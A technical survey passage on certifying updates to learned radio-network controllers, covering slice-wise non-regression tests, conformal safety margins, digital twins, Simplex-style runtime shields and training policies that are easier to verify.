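An update can improve average performance and still harm one group of users. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) therefore tests each group separately. The groups, which the paper calls slices, are subsets of the data and are unrelated to network slices. The update enters service only if it passes in every group, and otherwise the old version stays.

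They warn against a tempting rule, which is to release an update unless a test detects harm. Let D be the measured change in a group's score, σ its standard error and τ the largest acceptable drop. The two rules are

no harm detected: D + 1.64σ ≥ −τ,
shown to be no worse: D − 1.64σ ≥ −τ.

With less data, the standard error σ grows, which makes the upper rule easier to pass and the lower rule harder. If the true drop is 0.20, the acceptable drop is 0.05 and σ is 0.10, the harmful update would be released 56% of the time under the upper rule and 0.08% of the time under the lower rule.

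Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that harmed one of 32 groups slightly more than the tolerance allowed, with 512 cases in each group. A rule that blocked the update only if harm was detected released it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required evidence from every group that any harm was within the tolerance released it in 2.6%, within the 5% target. Adding groups doesn't weaken this protection, because a harmful update would still have to pass by chance in the group it harms.

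The chance of releasing a harmful update rises with the number of attempts. When the researchers tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed, a harmful one got through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. An operator who retrains after each failed test and tries again on the same data runs the same risk. Small permitted drops in performance can also add up over a series of updates, just as differences between versions can.

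The method needs a lot of data. In a test on real images of handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test cases per digit, it kept the old version in all five runs, and did so again when the proposed versions were slightly more accurate on average. With the general-purpose bound used in that test and a tolerance of 3 points, an update that scores exactly as well as the old version needs about 6,700 cases per group to pass. If one of an operator's groups is emergency calls in full cells, collecting that many could take years.

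### Declaring where an update may act

DISCERN's label-free test fails for an update meant to change many decisions. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) gives an example in which the intended region makes up 8.9% of traffic and the update changes 23.7% of decisions there. Even if no decisions changed elsewhere, the two versions would disagree on 2.1% of all cases.

Their solution is a declared change envelope. Before training, the developer commits to a region of inputs by publishing a hash of its definition, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the definition. After training, every changed decision outside the region counts as leakage, even if the change is an improvement. Measuring leakage requires independent cases that were not used to train or select the update, but those cases don't need labels.

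When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned language models in the ordinary way for one domain or one policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. Leakage dropped when they also trained the new version to reproduce the old one's decisions on unlabelled examples, much as Pham and Sun did with inputs from certified regions. They could then certify leakage below 5% from a few hundred to a few thousand samples. This worked for multiple-choice decisions but not for open-ended chat, where regrouping the inputs changed the substance of 11% to 21% of answers even when the model stayed the same.

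A radio operator might declare that an update will change allocations only when more than 80% of the resource blocks are in use. This fits the EU AI Act's treatment of changes planned in advance. A radio policy that always gives the same action for the same input also avoids the problem with chat. For a network as small as CMARS, differential verification might even prove that nothing changes by more than a set amount when usage is at or below 80%. The certificate covers only where the update acts, so the operator still has to show that the changes above 80% are good.

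### Limiting how far an output can move

Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, keep the old network frozen and let a learned component adjust its internal values while it processes an input. A checker then calculates how far the adjustments could have moved the output. If it can confirm that

p_new(c) ≥ e^(−H) · p_old(c) for every possible answer c,

the adjusted output goes out, and otherwise the old one does. Here p is the probability that the network assigns to an answer and H is a budget fixed in advance. This floor is a proved limit that holds for every input, whether or not it resembles the test data.

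With H = 0.1, an answer that had a probability of 0.70 keeps at least 0.63, so it remains the most probable answer. But if the two leading answers had probabilities of 0.36 and 0.34, they can change places. For a policy that picks the highest-scoring allocation, the floor would therefore protect clear decisions but not close ones, including those where a small change can move an allocation from 3 blocks to 29.

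Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez's claims about accuracy are statistical. On a large citation network, they found with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.95% of calls got worse by more than a small tolerance and fewer than 0.51% of items went from a right answer to a wrong one. The average gain was small, and the calculation took 1.42 times as long as running the old network alone.

### A conformal margin for URLLC

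Conformal prediction turns past forecasting errors into a safety margin. Suppose a forecaster has made 99 errors of different sizes. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the past errors. Adding that amount to the next forecast gives an upper bound that holds 95% of the time, however poor the forecaster is. By the same argument, a bound that fails only once in a million requires 999,999 past errors.

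Hussain, Gurer and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN*, use such a margin in a cell shared by URLLC and broadband users. Learned policies propose an allocation, which then stays fixed for several time slots. Before it takes effect, a program tests for each URLLC user whether

cautious data rate ≥ rate needed for (queue + forecast arrivals + margin).

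The cautious rate allows for errors in predicting the channel. The margin is based on the largest underestimate of any URLLC user's traffic in each recent interval. If a user fails the test, the program moves resource blocks from broadband users, up to a limit. If that isn't enough, it makes a best-effort allocation without a guarantee.

Let δ be the permitted probability that traffic exceeds the forecast plus the margin, and ε the permitted probability that the channel is worse than the cautious estimate. The probability that an allocation passes the test and still falls short is then at most δ + ε. In simulations at normal load, the whole framework missed 64% fewer deadlines than the best alternative. It was also the only method that, on average, met both the deadline target and the minimum rate for the worst-served broadband user.

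The bound covers only the first slot of each interval. It also assumes that channel errors follow a bell curve of known width and that the margin covers the traffic as often as intended. The simulated traffic switches between calm periods and bursts that the controller cannot observe directly. Errors recorded during a calm period poorly predict those at the start of a burst, so Hussain and colleagues suggest checking how often the margin actually covers the traffic.

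### When traffic stops resembling the sample

Apart from the proved probability floor, all these guarantees assume that future situations resemble the sampled ones. Even a very large sample can provide little evidence about a rare condition. If three million failure-free trials include 30 from times when a neighbouring base station was down, those 30 can rule out only failure rates above about 10% in that condition. If the neighbour then stays down for a whole day, the one-in-a-million bound doesn't apply to that day.

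Gradual change causes errors too. Balachandran measured how often DISCERN's bounds missed the true difference at some point in a run, which should happen in at most 5% of runs. It happened in 6.4% of runs with slowly drifting data and 15.9% with sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases almost eliminated the errors under slow drift and reduced them to 6.5% under bursts. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) lists a conformal method for O-RAN that recalibrates when operating conditions differ from those in the calibration data.

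Logs can also mislead by omitting information. *What If We Had Used a Different App?* (2024) uses a log to estimate what would have happened if the controller had chosen the other action, and puts conformal error bars around the estimate. The method assumes that the log contains everything the controller used to decide. *Confounding-Valid Conformal Inference for Counterfactual KPIs in Wireless Networks* (Qchohi, Moysen Cortes and Zecchin, 2026) tested that assumption on a simulated controller that chose between two schedulers, with a log that omitted the number of free resource blocks. The error bars were meant to contain the true result 90% of the time. They did so about 91% of the time when the controller ignored the number of free blocks, but only about 78% of the time when it decided by that number alone.

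Their remedy adds a small set of decisions made at random, which removes the link between the hidden number and the choice. With 7,000 ordinary records and 50 random ones, the guaranteed coverage is 87.5%, whatever the log omits. But random decisions can harm service, and an operator is unlikely to want them on a link that controls a machine.

One conformal method does not need the assumption about future traffic. The scheduler in *Guaranteed Dynamic Scheduling of Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Traffic via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2023) reserves more slots for URLLC after a failure and slightly fewer after each success. The long-run share of successful frames approaches the target for any sequence of traffic. In one simulation with a forecaster that underestimated changes in traffic, an ordinary scheduler served 82% of frames successfully, while the adaptive one met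 the 90% target. The guarantee covers only the average over time, so with a 99% target over 4,000 frames, the 40 allowed failures could all occur in a row.

### What a digital twin adds and hides

A digital twin can supply situations that the records lack. Unlike shadow mode, it lets the new version act and simulates the consequences. In the twin, engineers can switch off a neighbouring base station a thousand times or run three million trials without risking anyone's service.

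The resulting bound applies to the twin. If d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the twin and the real network give to any event, then

P(failure in the network) ≤ P(failure in the twin) + d.

Three million simulated runs without a failure limit the first term to one in a million. If d is 1%, the bound for the real network is still about 1%, and more simulation cannot lower it. Showing that d is below one in a million would take millions of real measurements.

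A twin that matches the live network's average measurements can still miss failures. For the earlier machine that tolerates three losses in a row, a twin with the right loss rate but independent losses would miss almost all of the failures that bursts cause. An engineer should therefore compare the lengths of loss runs in the twin with those in the live network, and repeat the comparison after an update, since a new policy can change the run lengths.

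A failure in the twin is useful even when the twin's failure rates are unreliable. An engineer can check whether the same situation could occur in the real network and, if so, add it to the stored counterexamples.

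## Checking each action at run time

An operator can also leave a new policy unproved and check its actions as it proposes them. A shield is a small program between the policy and the network that approves, alters or blocks each action. For CMARS, a shield that enforces the slice's floor needs one line:

final allocation = max(π(x), b(x)),

where π(x) is the policy's allocation and b(x) is the number of blocks the slice needs. As long as enough blocks are free, the slice gets at least b(x) whatever the policy's weights are. In the counterexample where a tiny change in the inputs cut the allocation from 9 blocks to 1, a floor of 8 would have limited the loss to one block.

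Checking each action separately is not enough to enforce a limit on what happens over time, because an action that is acceptable now can lead to a situation where nothing can prevent a violation. Engineers therefore often add a simple, trusted fallback controller that takes over before that point. This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of them acts.

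### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, defines three sets of network states, each contained in the one before:

- The safe set contains every state that respects the limit.
- The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can bring the network back to normal without leaving the safe set.
- The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor leaves the learned policy in control. When the state leaves this set, the fallback takes over.

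The queue example used earlier to explain proofs over time shows why the sets differ. The queue must never exceed 7 packets, up to 4 packets arrive per interval, and each allocated block sends one packet. An order for blocks takes effect one interval after the report it is based on. Suppose the learned policy always orders at least 3 blocks and the fallback always orders 5. The table shows the case where 3 blocks are in force.

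| Packets waiting | What can happen next | Smallest set that contains the state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | At most 6 packets wait in the next interval, and the fallback can still take over then | Trigger set |
| 6 | The queue can reach 7. It then shrinks if the fallback has ordered 5 blocks, but can reach 8 if the policy has ordered 3 | Recoverable set |
| 7 | The queue can reach 8 in the next interval, whatever either controller orders now | Safe set |

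A monitor that waits until the queue reaches its limit of 7 therefore switches too late. According to Al-Eryani, applied work often confuses the recoverable set with the safe set.

Delay shrinks the two inner sets. If 3 blocks stay in force while an order is on its way, each extra interval of delay lowers both the 5 and the 6 in the table by one. With a total delay of four intervals, the trigger set is empty, so the fallback would have to control the slice permanently.

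*Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026) measured the effect of delay on policy updates. In simulation, 150 new controllers of widely varying quality each replaced a trusted one. When commands took effect at once, outright replacement caused an average of 47.02 "violation-steps", the paper's measure of harm. Rolling back when a service measurement crossed a threshold reduced this to 20.53, and blending in the new controller gradually, giving it less weight when there were signs of instability, reduced it to 7.57. Blending therefore caused 83.9% fewer violation-steps than outright replacement, but only 5.6% fewer when commands were delayed by 40 control steps. The 3GPP work on managing learned models sets no limit on this delay.

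The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it returns control once the system is safe and stable. If the queue's monitor returned control as soon as the state was back in the trigger set, control could switch in every interval during a long busy period. If it waited until the queue had fallen to 4 packets, control would switch every three or four intervals.

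The recoverable set takes a few lines of arithmetic to compute for this queue, but it is much harder to find for a real network. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the choice between computing the set during operation, which takes processing time, and using a fixed approximation computed in advance. The approximation is fast but has to be conservative, so the fallback takes over more often than necessary.

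### Why the proof survives an update

A shield can also correct single orders without handing over control. Let q be the number of waiting packets, u the blocks now in force and v the policy's order for the next interval. The shield accepts v if

v ≥ max(q − u, 0) + 1,

and otherwise raises it to this minimum. The proof is by induction:

- Suppose that q exceeds u by at most 3, which is true of an empty queue.
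- The next queue is then at most max(q − u, 0) + 4, which is at most 7.
- The next queue also exceeds v by at most 3, because v is at least max(q − u, 0) + 1. The same argument therefore applies in the next interval.

This proof does not depend on how the policy chooses v, so it covers every past and future version, and an update requires no solver. The queue overflowed under the retrained policy, which orders 3 blocks when 6 packets are waiting and 3 blocks are in force. The shield raises this order to 4, and the queue stays within its limit. The shield never changes an order from the original policy.

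Engineers developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, they first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running.

The same kind of proof works for models far too large to verify. *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner* (2026) applies it to a language model that plans actions in a 5G core network. Each plan consists of an intent, a mode and a set of handlers. A fixed table lists the handlers allowed for each intent, and a validator removes any others from the plan. If the validator cannot decode the model's output, it uses a plan from a deterministic fallback. Every plan that takes effect is therefore within the allowed scope, whatever text the model produces, though it may still be a poor plan.

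A shield's proof must be repeated if the limits, the available actions or the assumptions about the surroundings change. The system must also start in a state that the safe controller can handle, as *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires for its safety guarantee. An operator should therefore not switch on a shield when the queue is already beyond recovery.

The shield must also always permit at least one action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield non-blocking if every permitted action leads only to states in which some action is again permitted, even when the transition probabilities are uncertain. The queue's shield never requires more than 4 blocks, so it is non-blocking if 4 are always available. If an energy-saving xApp capped the slice at 3, no action would be permitted in states where the shield requires 4.

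*FAROS*, the O-RAN slicing controller, is less rigorous when none of its shortlisted actions is feasible. It executes one fixed action in risky states and another in all other states, without checking that either action is feasible. It also replaces a feasible proposal when another action scores at least 0.015 higher. This may improve performance, but it goes beyond what a shield needs to do.

### The Ericsson shield for antenna tilt

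*Safe RAN control*, the 2021 work from Ericsson, uses a requirement in temporal logic to determine which tilt changes to block. The shield's construction takes four steps:

1. A program collects records of the policy's training in a simulator. It keeps only the measurements that the requirement mentions and sorts their values into bins.
2. From the records, it estimates how likely each action is to lead from one combination of bins to another. This gives a Markov decision process.
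3. It translates the requirement into an automaton, a small state machine that follows a run and determines whether the run satisfies the requirement. It combines the automaton for the opposite requirement with the learned process and searches for violating runs.
4. During operation, the shield blocks an action that has a 10% probability of leading to a violating run.

The researchers tested the shield in a simulated city network. For a requirement on signal-to-noise ratio, coverage and quality, the share of safe states rose from 76% to 81.6%. They also report 639 unsafe states with the shield and 994 without it. The total reward rose by 68.5%, but this figure is hard to interpret because both totals are positive and the printed reward formula cannot give a positive number.

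This shield reduced risk but did not guarantee safety, since 18.4% of states were still unsafe. The 10% threshold lets some dangerous actions through, and the probabilities are estimates from a model that ignores most of the measurements. The researchers left to future work both the effect of ignoring those measurements and any guarantee that accounts for errors in the model. This shield also depends more on the policy than the queue's shield does, because its records come from one policy's training. An update that behaves very differently may reach situations for which there are few records.

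Sometimes no permitted run exists. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021), a short demonstration of the same tool, has the user relax the requirement in that case. An operator can relax a coverage target but not a legal limit.

Another Ericsson design, described in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi et al., 2020), treats an action as safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline, such as existing tilt rules. A neural network predicts the result of each proposed tilt, and the shield picks the one with the best prediction. Early in training, the shielded learner closely followed the rules and slightly outperformed them, while an unshielded learner did much worse than the rules. The method needs an acceptable baseline, and its predictions become less accurate in situations unlike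 the training data.

### Decision trees in Open RAN

In *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) use decision trees for checks during operation because they consider solvers too slow. A decision tree reaches its answer through a short series of comparisons. Their tree runs beside an agent that sets each slice's resource blocks and scheduling method every 250 milliseconds.

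The tree predicts which slice a user belongs to from the user's data rate, number of transmitted packets and buffer size. The operator already knows the correct slice, so it can detect wrong predictions, which may mean that the slice's traffic has drifted from the training data or that different xApps have made conflicting settings. The researchers tested trees for two agents, with 10,000 samples each. The trees were right 82% of the time for the agent that favours broadband throughput and 91% for the agent that favours URLLC. A generative model produced part of the broadband data.

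These figures are too low to justify blocking actions automatically. Even the better tree assigned 13% of the URLLC samples to another slice. If each of those raised an alarm and a sample arrived with every decision, each URLLC user would cause an alarm about every two seconds. The tree also doesn't take the agent's new allocation as input, so it can detect a bad allocation only after the measurements change. Soundrarajan and colleagues say the method checks consistency and gives no formal guarantee. They describe it as fast enough for near-real-time use but report no measured delay.

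### VeriRAN

Basaran and Dressler (2026), in *VeriRAN*, a conference poster from October 2026, check the allocation before it takes effect. Two agents, one concerned with radio conditions and one with service agreements, each propose how to divide capacity among broadband, URLLC and AI traffic. A fixed formula combines the proposals, and a shield then applies these rules once a second:

- Broadband gets at least 20%, URLLC at least 25% and AI traffic at least 10%.
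- The minimum for URLLC rises to 40% under stress, for example when URLLC demand is high or measurements are out of date.
- No share may change by more than 20 percentage points at once.
- In severe conditions, the shield ignores the proposal. It mixes 45% of the previous division with 55% of a safe one, which gives broadband 28%, URLLC 55% and AI traffic 17%.

These rules are simple enough to check by hand. Even if URLLC had its lowest normal share of 25%, the fallback would raise it to 0.45 × 25% + 0.55 × 55% = 41.5%, so it always meets the higher minimum. But the fallback can slightly exceed the limit on changes. If the previous division was 65%, 25% and 10%, broadband's share falls by 20.35 points to 44.65%. The poster does not specify whether the limit applies to the fallback.

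| | Fixed shares | One agent | Two agents, no shield | VeriRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (Mbps) | 132.25 | 133.77 | 132.75 | 130.32 |
| URLLC violations | 2.05% | 7.30% | 1.66% | 0.40% |
| URLLC latency, 99th percentile (ms) | 5.34 | 77.69 | 3.43 | 2.43 |
| Overall score | 0.978 | 0.927 | 0.992 | 0.974 |

The shield removed about three quarters of the violations and reduced throughput by 1.8%. Basaran and Dressler write that it "eliminates" violations, but they report a remaining violation rate of 0.40%. The shield's overall score was lower than that of the unshielded agents and even that of fixed shares, though the researchers don't explain in the poster how they calculated the score.

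The shield blocked 7.53% of actions and clipped another 42.60%, so it was in effect a third controller, changing about half of what the agents proposed. The test also used replayed data, in which every controller received the same sequence of network states. A share that was too small in one second therefore did not lengthen the queue in the next, although many failures in a live network develop that way.

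### Time for the check

The shield and the policy run within an xApp's control loop, which lasts 10 milliseconds to 1 second. *SoK* (2026), a review of decision-making in network control loops, lists collecting measurements, communication and carrying out the action as other tasks that share this time.

Three testbeds show roughly how long each part takes. *Toward Native ISAC Support in O-RAN Architectures for 6G* (2026) measured a loop for radio sensing. In *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN*, Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues (2026) compiled small network-state classifiers directly into an xApp. The last row comes from the testbed for AURA, the arbiter between competing agents described earlier.

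| Part of the loop | Measured time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements arrive | 3.9 ms (median), 10.2 ms (95th percentile) | *Toward Native ISAC Support* |
| A small model computes its output | 0.001 to 0.025 ms | Obiuwevwi and colleagues |
| A command is delivered | 0.7 ms (median) | *Toward Native ISAC Support* |
| A new quota takes effect through a file reload | 265 ms (median), 217 to 339 ms (range) | Hashemi Natanzi and Tang |

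In a 10-millisecond loop, the median times for measurements and commands leave about 5.4 milliseconds for the policy and the shield together. A shield that makes a few comparisons should need even less computation than the small models. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang found their arbiter's computing time negligible compared with the delay in applying a change. But the measurements alone took 10 milliseconds or more in 6.6% of the sensing testbed's samples, so a shield in such a loop needs a rule for late reports, such as assuming worst-case traffic since the last report.

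Slower checks do not fit within most xApp loops. Gurobi, for example, averaged 0.87 seconds per query about a network the size of CMARS. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) splits the work between the two RAN intelligent controllers. The faster one only compares actions with limits computed in advance and passes any action outside them to the slower one, where several validators can vote on it. The faster controller also looks for suspicious patterns after actions have taken effect. The paper acknowledges that this is less safe than fully checking every action. The slower controller's loop takes more than a second, so the previous action or a fallback has to stay in place while it checks the new one.

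### What a shield leaves open

A shield enforces only the rules written into it. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) makes this point about SHIELD-RIC, which filters a language model's repair actions through a fixed set of conditions and guarantees compliance with only those conditions. VeriRAN's shield can guarantee URLLC 40% of the capacity, but 40% may be too little to deliver the messages on time when the signal is weak. The queue's shield assumes that every block carries a packet, so the queue can exceed 7 if fading spoils one block per interval. The guarantee also assumes that the shield receives trustworthy measurements.

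Some limits have no simple formula. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects an action by formula where it can. If the corrected action still seems likely to harm service, its shield substitutes a past action that worked well in a similar situation. This is reasonable, but past success is only statistical evidence that the action will work again. *SlicePlanner* (2026) learns its rules from data, rejects any slice setting that contradicts them, and refreshes the rules as the network changes. The rejection is exact, but each refresh changes the shield, so somebody has to check that the new rules still express the requirement.

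Shields can also worsen service. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* points out that most shields intervene only when the policy is about to take an unsafe action. By then the remaining safe actions may all be poor, so the paper proposes a shield that looks further ahead.

A shield can keep a bad update within the safety limit, but the network may still perform worse than before. Suppose a faulty version always orders zero blocks for the queue. The shield raises every order to the minimum, and in a long busy period the queue stays at 7 packets. This is within the limit, but the original policy would average 5.5 packets under the same traffic. An operator should therefore record how often the shield intervenes and treat a rise after an update as a reason to roll back. The statistical tests for updates remain useful, and engineers can apply them to the policy and shield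 together. Two versions are then equivalent in service if they differ only where the shield corrects both to the same action.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends complementing verification with run-time enforcement, especially while complete proofs of realistic learned systems remain infeasible. A partial proof makes a shield more useful. If a verifier has proved that the policy meets the floor in most of the operating region, the shield will never intervene there, and engineers can concentrate on the remaining inputs when they estimate how much the shield will reduce service.

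## Building policies that are easier to verify

Engineers can make a policy easier to verify through the way they build and train it. The toy slice policy used earlier had the formula

share = 0.3 + ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.5),

and interval arithmetic could show only that the share never falls below −0.2. For every demand d between 0 and 1, a simpler formula gives the same share:

share = 0.8 − ReLU(0.5 − d).

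Here ReLU(0.5 − d) lies between 0 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the share, 0.3 to 0.8. The two policies make identical decisions, but the second has one neuron instead of two, and even the crudest method can prove in one pass that its share stays above the 0.25 floor.

### Smaller and simpler networks

Training rarely finds the simplest form of a function, but an engineer can at least limit the network's size. Zangooei and colleagues trained Pensieve, a video-streaming agent, once with 103,174 parameters and once with 27,142. The two versions earned almost the same reward. When they checked whether a rise in throughput could sharply lower the picture quality, the smaller version left about 45% fewer queries undecided. It also depended less on the choice of solver. About 35% of its resolved queries could be settled by only one of the two solvers, compared with about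 60% for the larger version.

The 45% comes from one pair of networks and one property, so it may not carry over to other policies. Training matters as well as size. The share of undecided queries varied between checkpoints of the same network, because further training can make the boundaries between actions more complicated. Adding a third hidden layer also made CMARS, the slice allocator, harder to verify. It therefore makes sense to train several small candidates and compare their verification results as well as their rewards.

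Reducing the number of inputs and actions also makes a policy easier to verify. The congestion controller Aurora performs about as well with two past decisions in its input as with ten, which cuts its inputs from 30 to 6. Verifying the three CMARS properties takes 420 queries with 30 allocations and 112 with 15.

An engineer can also choose an architecture that guarantees a property. In the one-neuron policy above, demand passes through two weights, −1 into the neuron and −1 out of it. The product of these weights is positive, so more demand never lowers the share. If training can change the sizes of the weights but not their signs, this property holds after every update, and the engineer doesn't need a solver to check it.

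CMARS would need a different output layer to ensure that allocations don't shrink as demand rises. It scores each possible allocation and picks the one with the highest score, so even if every score rises with demand, a smaller allocation can overtake a larger one. A network with a single output that rises with demand, rounded to a whole number of blocks, avoids this problem. It also makes a jump like the one from 3 blocks to 29 less likely, because the output would have to pass through every value in between over a tiny change in the inputs.

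### Bounds during training

*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) puts a verifier inside the training loop. The system, later renamed Canopy, builds on Orca, a learned controller of internet congestion. Orca adjusts the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit without an acknowledgement. A conventional algorithm, TCP Cubic, proposes a window, and Orca multiplies it by 2^(2a), where a is the neural network's output between −1 and 1, so Orca can cut the window to a quarter or quadruple it. In one test, delays were low and Cubic proposed a window above 100, but Orca kept reducing it to below 50 and left much of the link unused.

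C3 measures delay on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds two requirements. The window must not grow if recent queueing delays have all been at least 0.75, and it must not shrink if they have all been at most 0.25. At each training step, the verifier takes the current weights and measurements, replaces the measured delays with the whole range from 0.75 to 1, and uses interval arithmetic to bound the change in the window. It then does the same for low delays. The score for each requirement is the fraction of the computed range that the requirement allows. For example, if the change lies between −3 and 2 and only changes up to 0 are allowed, the score is 3/5.

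The training reward is 75% ordinary reward and 25% verifier score. A pass-or-fail score would be less useful because an untrained network would nearly always fail, so the score would not reflect progress toward passing.

Each certificate applies to only one moment of operation, because the delays vary over a range while throughput, packet loss and the other inputs keep their measured values. For evaluation, Yang and colleagues divided the delay range into 50 parts and counted a moment as certified only if all 50 passed. The table shows their results on 22 records of changing bandwidth. The ranges in the table cover different kinds of link and, for the first two rows, different buffer sizes.

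| Requirement | Moments certified with C3 | Compared with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| High delay: do not enlarge the window | 50% to 66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times as many |
| Low delay: do not shrink the window | 62% to 71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times as many |
| 5% noise in delay changes the window by at most 1% | 44% to 70% | Orca below 5% |

The last row comes from a separate version of C3 trained for robustness. Even in the best case, 29% of moments had no certificate. Some of those moments may be safe, because interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of possible outputs.

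During Orca's own training, the ordinary reward rose while the verifier score fell. Training for average performance made the policy harder to certify, and the reward curve alone did not show this.

C3's 95th-percentile delay was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower with large ones. C3 also used slightly more of the available bandwidth with small buffers, but 7.5% less on highly variable links with large buffers. Under 5% noise, bandwidth use fell by up to 18% for Orca and by at most 2% for the robust version of C3. The main drawback was that C3 trained at about a fifth of Orca's speed.

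A slice policy could use the same approach, scoring how far the lower bound on its allocation falls below the floor. Like the methods that retrain under stored certificates, this approach makes a proof more likely to succeed, but every new version still needs checking. C3 does not handle requirements on sequences of actions, which would need a model of the network.

### Translating the policy into a decision tree

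A decision tree can replace the neural network in the proof, as well as run beside it in some run-time checks. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs and gives one action for that box. Suppose a leaf allocates 12 blocks whenever the signal quality is between 0.4 and 0.6. If a slice needs more blocks when the signal is weaker, the engineer only has to compare 12 with the need at 0.4. A tree with 1,800 leaves takes 1,800 such comparisons.

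In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained decision trees to imitate the neural policies of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for three targets. They used 100,000 recorded decisions and trained a separate tree for each drone. On new examples, the trees agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time. This required 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used only the raw inputs agreed 78.2% of the time. Zangooei and colleagues report that Metis, an earlier tool for networking policies, reached 84%.

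Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. For five drones, 16 of the 18 properties held, including all five safety properties. The calculated probability of a collision during a run was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and nearly four hours for seven.

These results concern the trees. In the remaining 2.1% of cases the networks do something else, and the model checker never examined those actions. The paper gives a worst-case bound on the effect:

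P(collision with networks) ≤ P(collision with trees) + H · ε,

where H is the number of steps in a run and ε the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps, the right-hand side is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To guarantee the 1% limit, the trees and networks could disagree in at most 0.0035% of cases.

The researchers therefore also simulated the neural policies for 10,000 runs. The neural policies collided in 0.2% of runs, and the other two safety figures compared were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees' results. This is reassuring, but it is statistical evidence about the neural policies, and the simulation would have provided it without the trees.

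Even for the trees, 0.3% is an estimate. The model describes neighbouring drones by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs and adds up the collision probabilities of all pairs. Farooq and Iqbal put the possible error at 0.08 points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs among seven drones. They write that the total would still be well below 1%, but an error of 1.68 points would put it above 1%. They do not claim a guaranteed upper bound, and they suggest replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges, which they estimate would raise the five-drone figure to about 0.8%.

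Deploying the trees instead of the networks would remove the gap between the two, but performance would be somewhat lower. In the model, the trees captured all three targets in time in 43.8% of runs, compared with 48.2% for the simulated networks. Chen, Milani and colleagues, who developed the tree-extraction method HYDRAVIPER, point out that trees used to act directly must both perform well and be efficient to compute, and that earlier methods for teams of agents sacrificed one for the other.

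Decision trees simplify proofs about single decisions much more than proofs about a system's behavior over time. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues show in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that no algorithm can settle every safety question about a tree-controlled system, even one with the simplest dynamics. An algorithm exists if the question covers only a finite period of the system's operation, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

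In the drone study, policies that sent one of 128 fixed messages were much easier for the trees to imitate than policies that sent lists of continuous numbers, which the trees matched only 85% to 86% of the time. The fixed-message policies were also three to four times as fast to verify, and all the policies completed their task about equally often. Engineers could likewise restrict cooperating xApps to a fixed set of messages.

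### Searching until a statistical test passes

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, automate the cycle of training, testing and retraining:

1. The program starts with a small set of simulated scenarios.
2. It searches for a policy that meets the requirements in all of them. To do this it changes the weights at random, runs the changed policies and moves the weights towards the changes that scored better.
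3. It tests the resulting policy on new random scenarios.
4. If the policy fails in some of them, the program adds those scenarios to its set and searches again. If the policy never fails, the program stops.

The final policy comes with a guarantee that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of scenarios break a safety requirement or earn less than a stated minimum reward. A single test at this level needs 459 scenarios without a failure, and the researchers report well over 1,000. The guarantee is statistical and applies to the simulator, although the researchers call the policies "formally verified".

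They tested SMC-ES on simulated robots. For a humanoid that must walk without falling, it guaranteed a minimum reward of 12,240, while the best competing method averaged 11,888 with no guarantee. For a four-legged robot, the guaranteed minimum was 6,505, well below the best average of 10,133, though comparing a minimum with an average puts SMC-ES at a disadvantage. Ordinary training seldom produces policies that pass this kind of test. Curcio and colleagues checked 25 published policies for safety alone, and only six passed.

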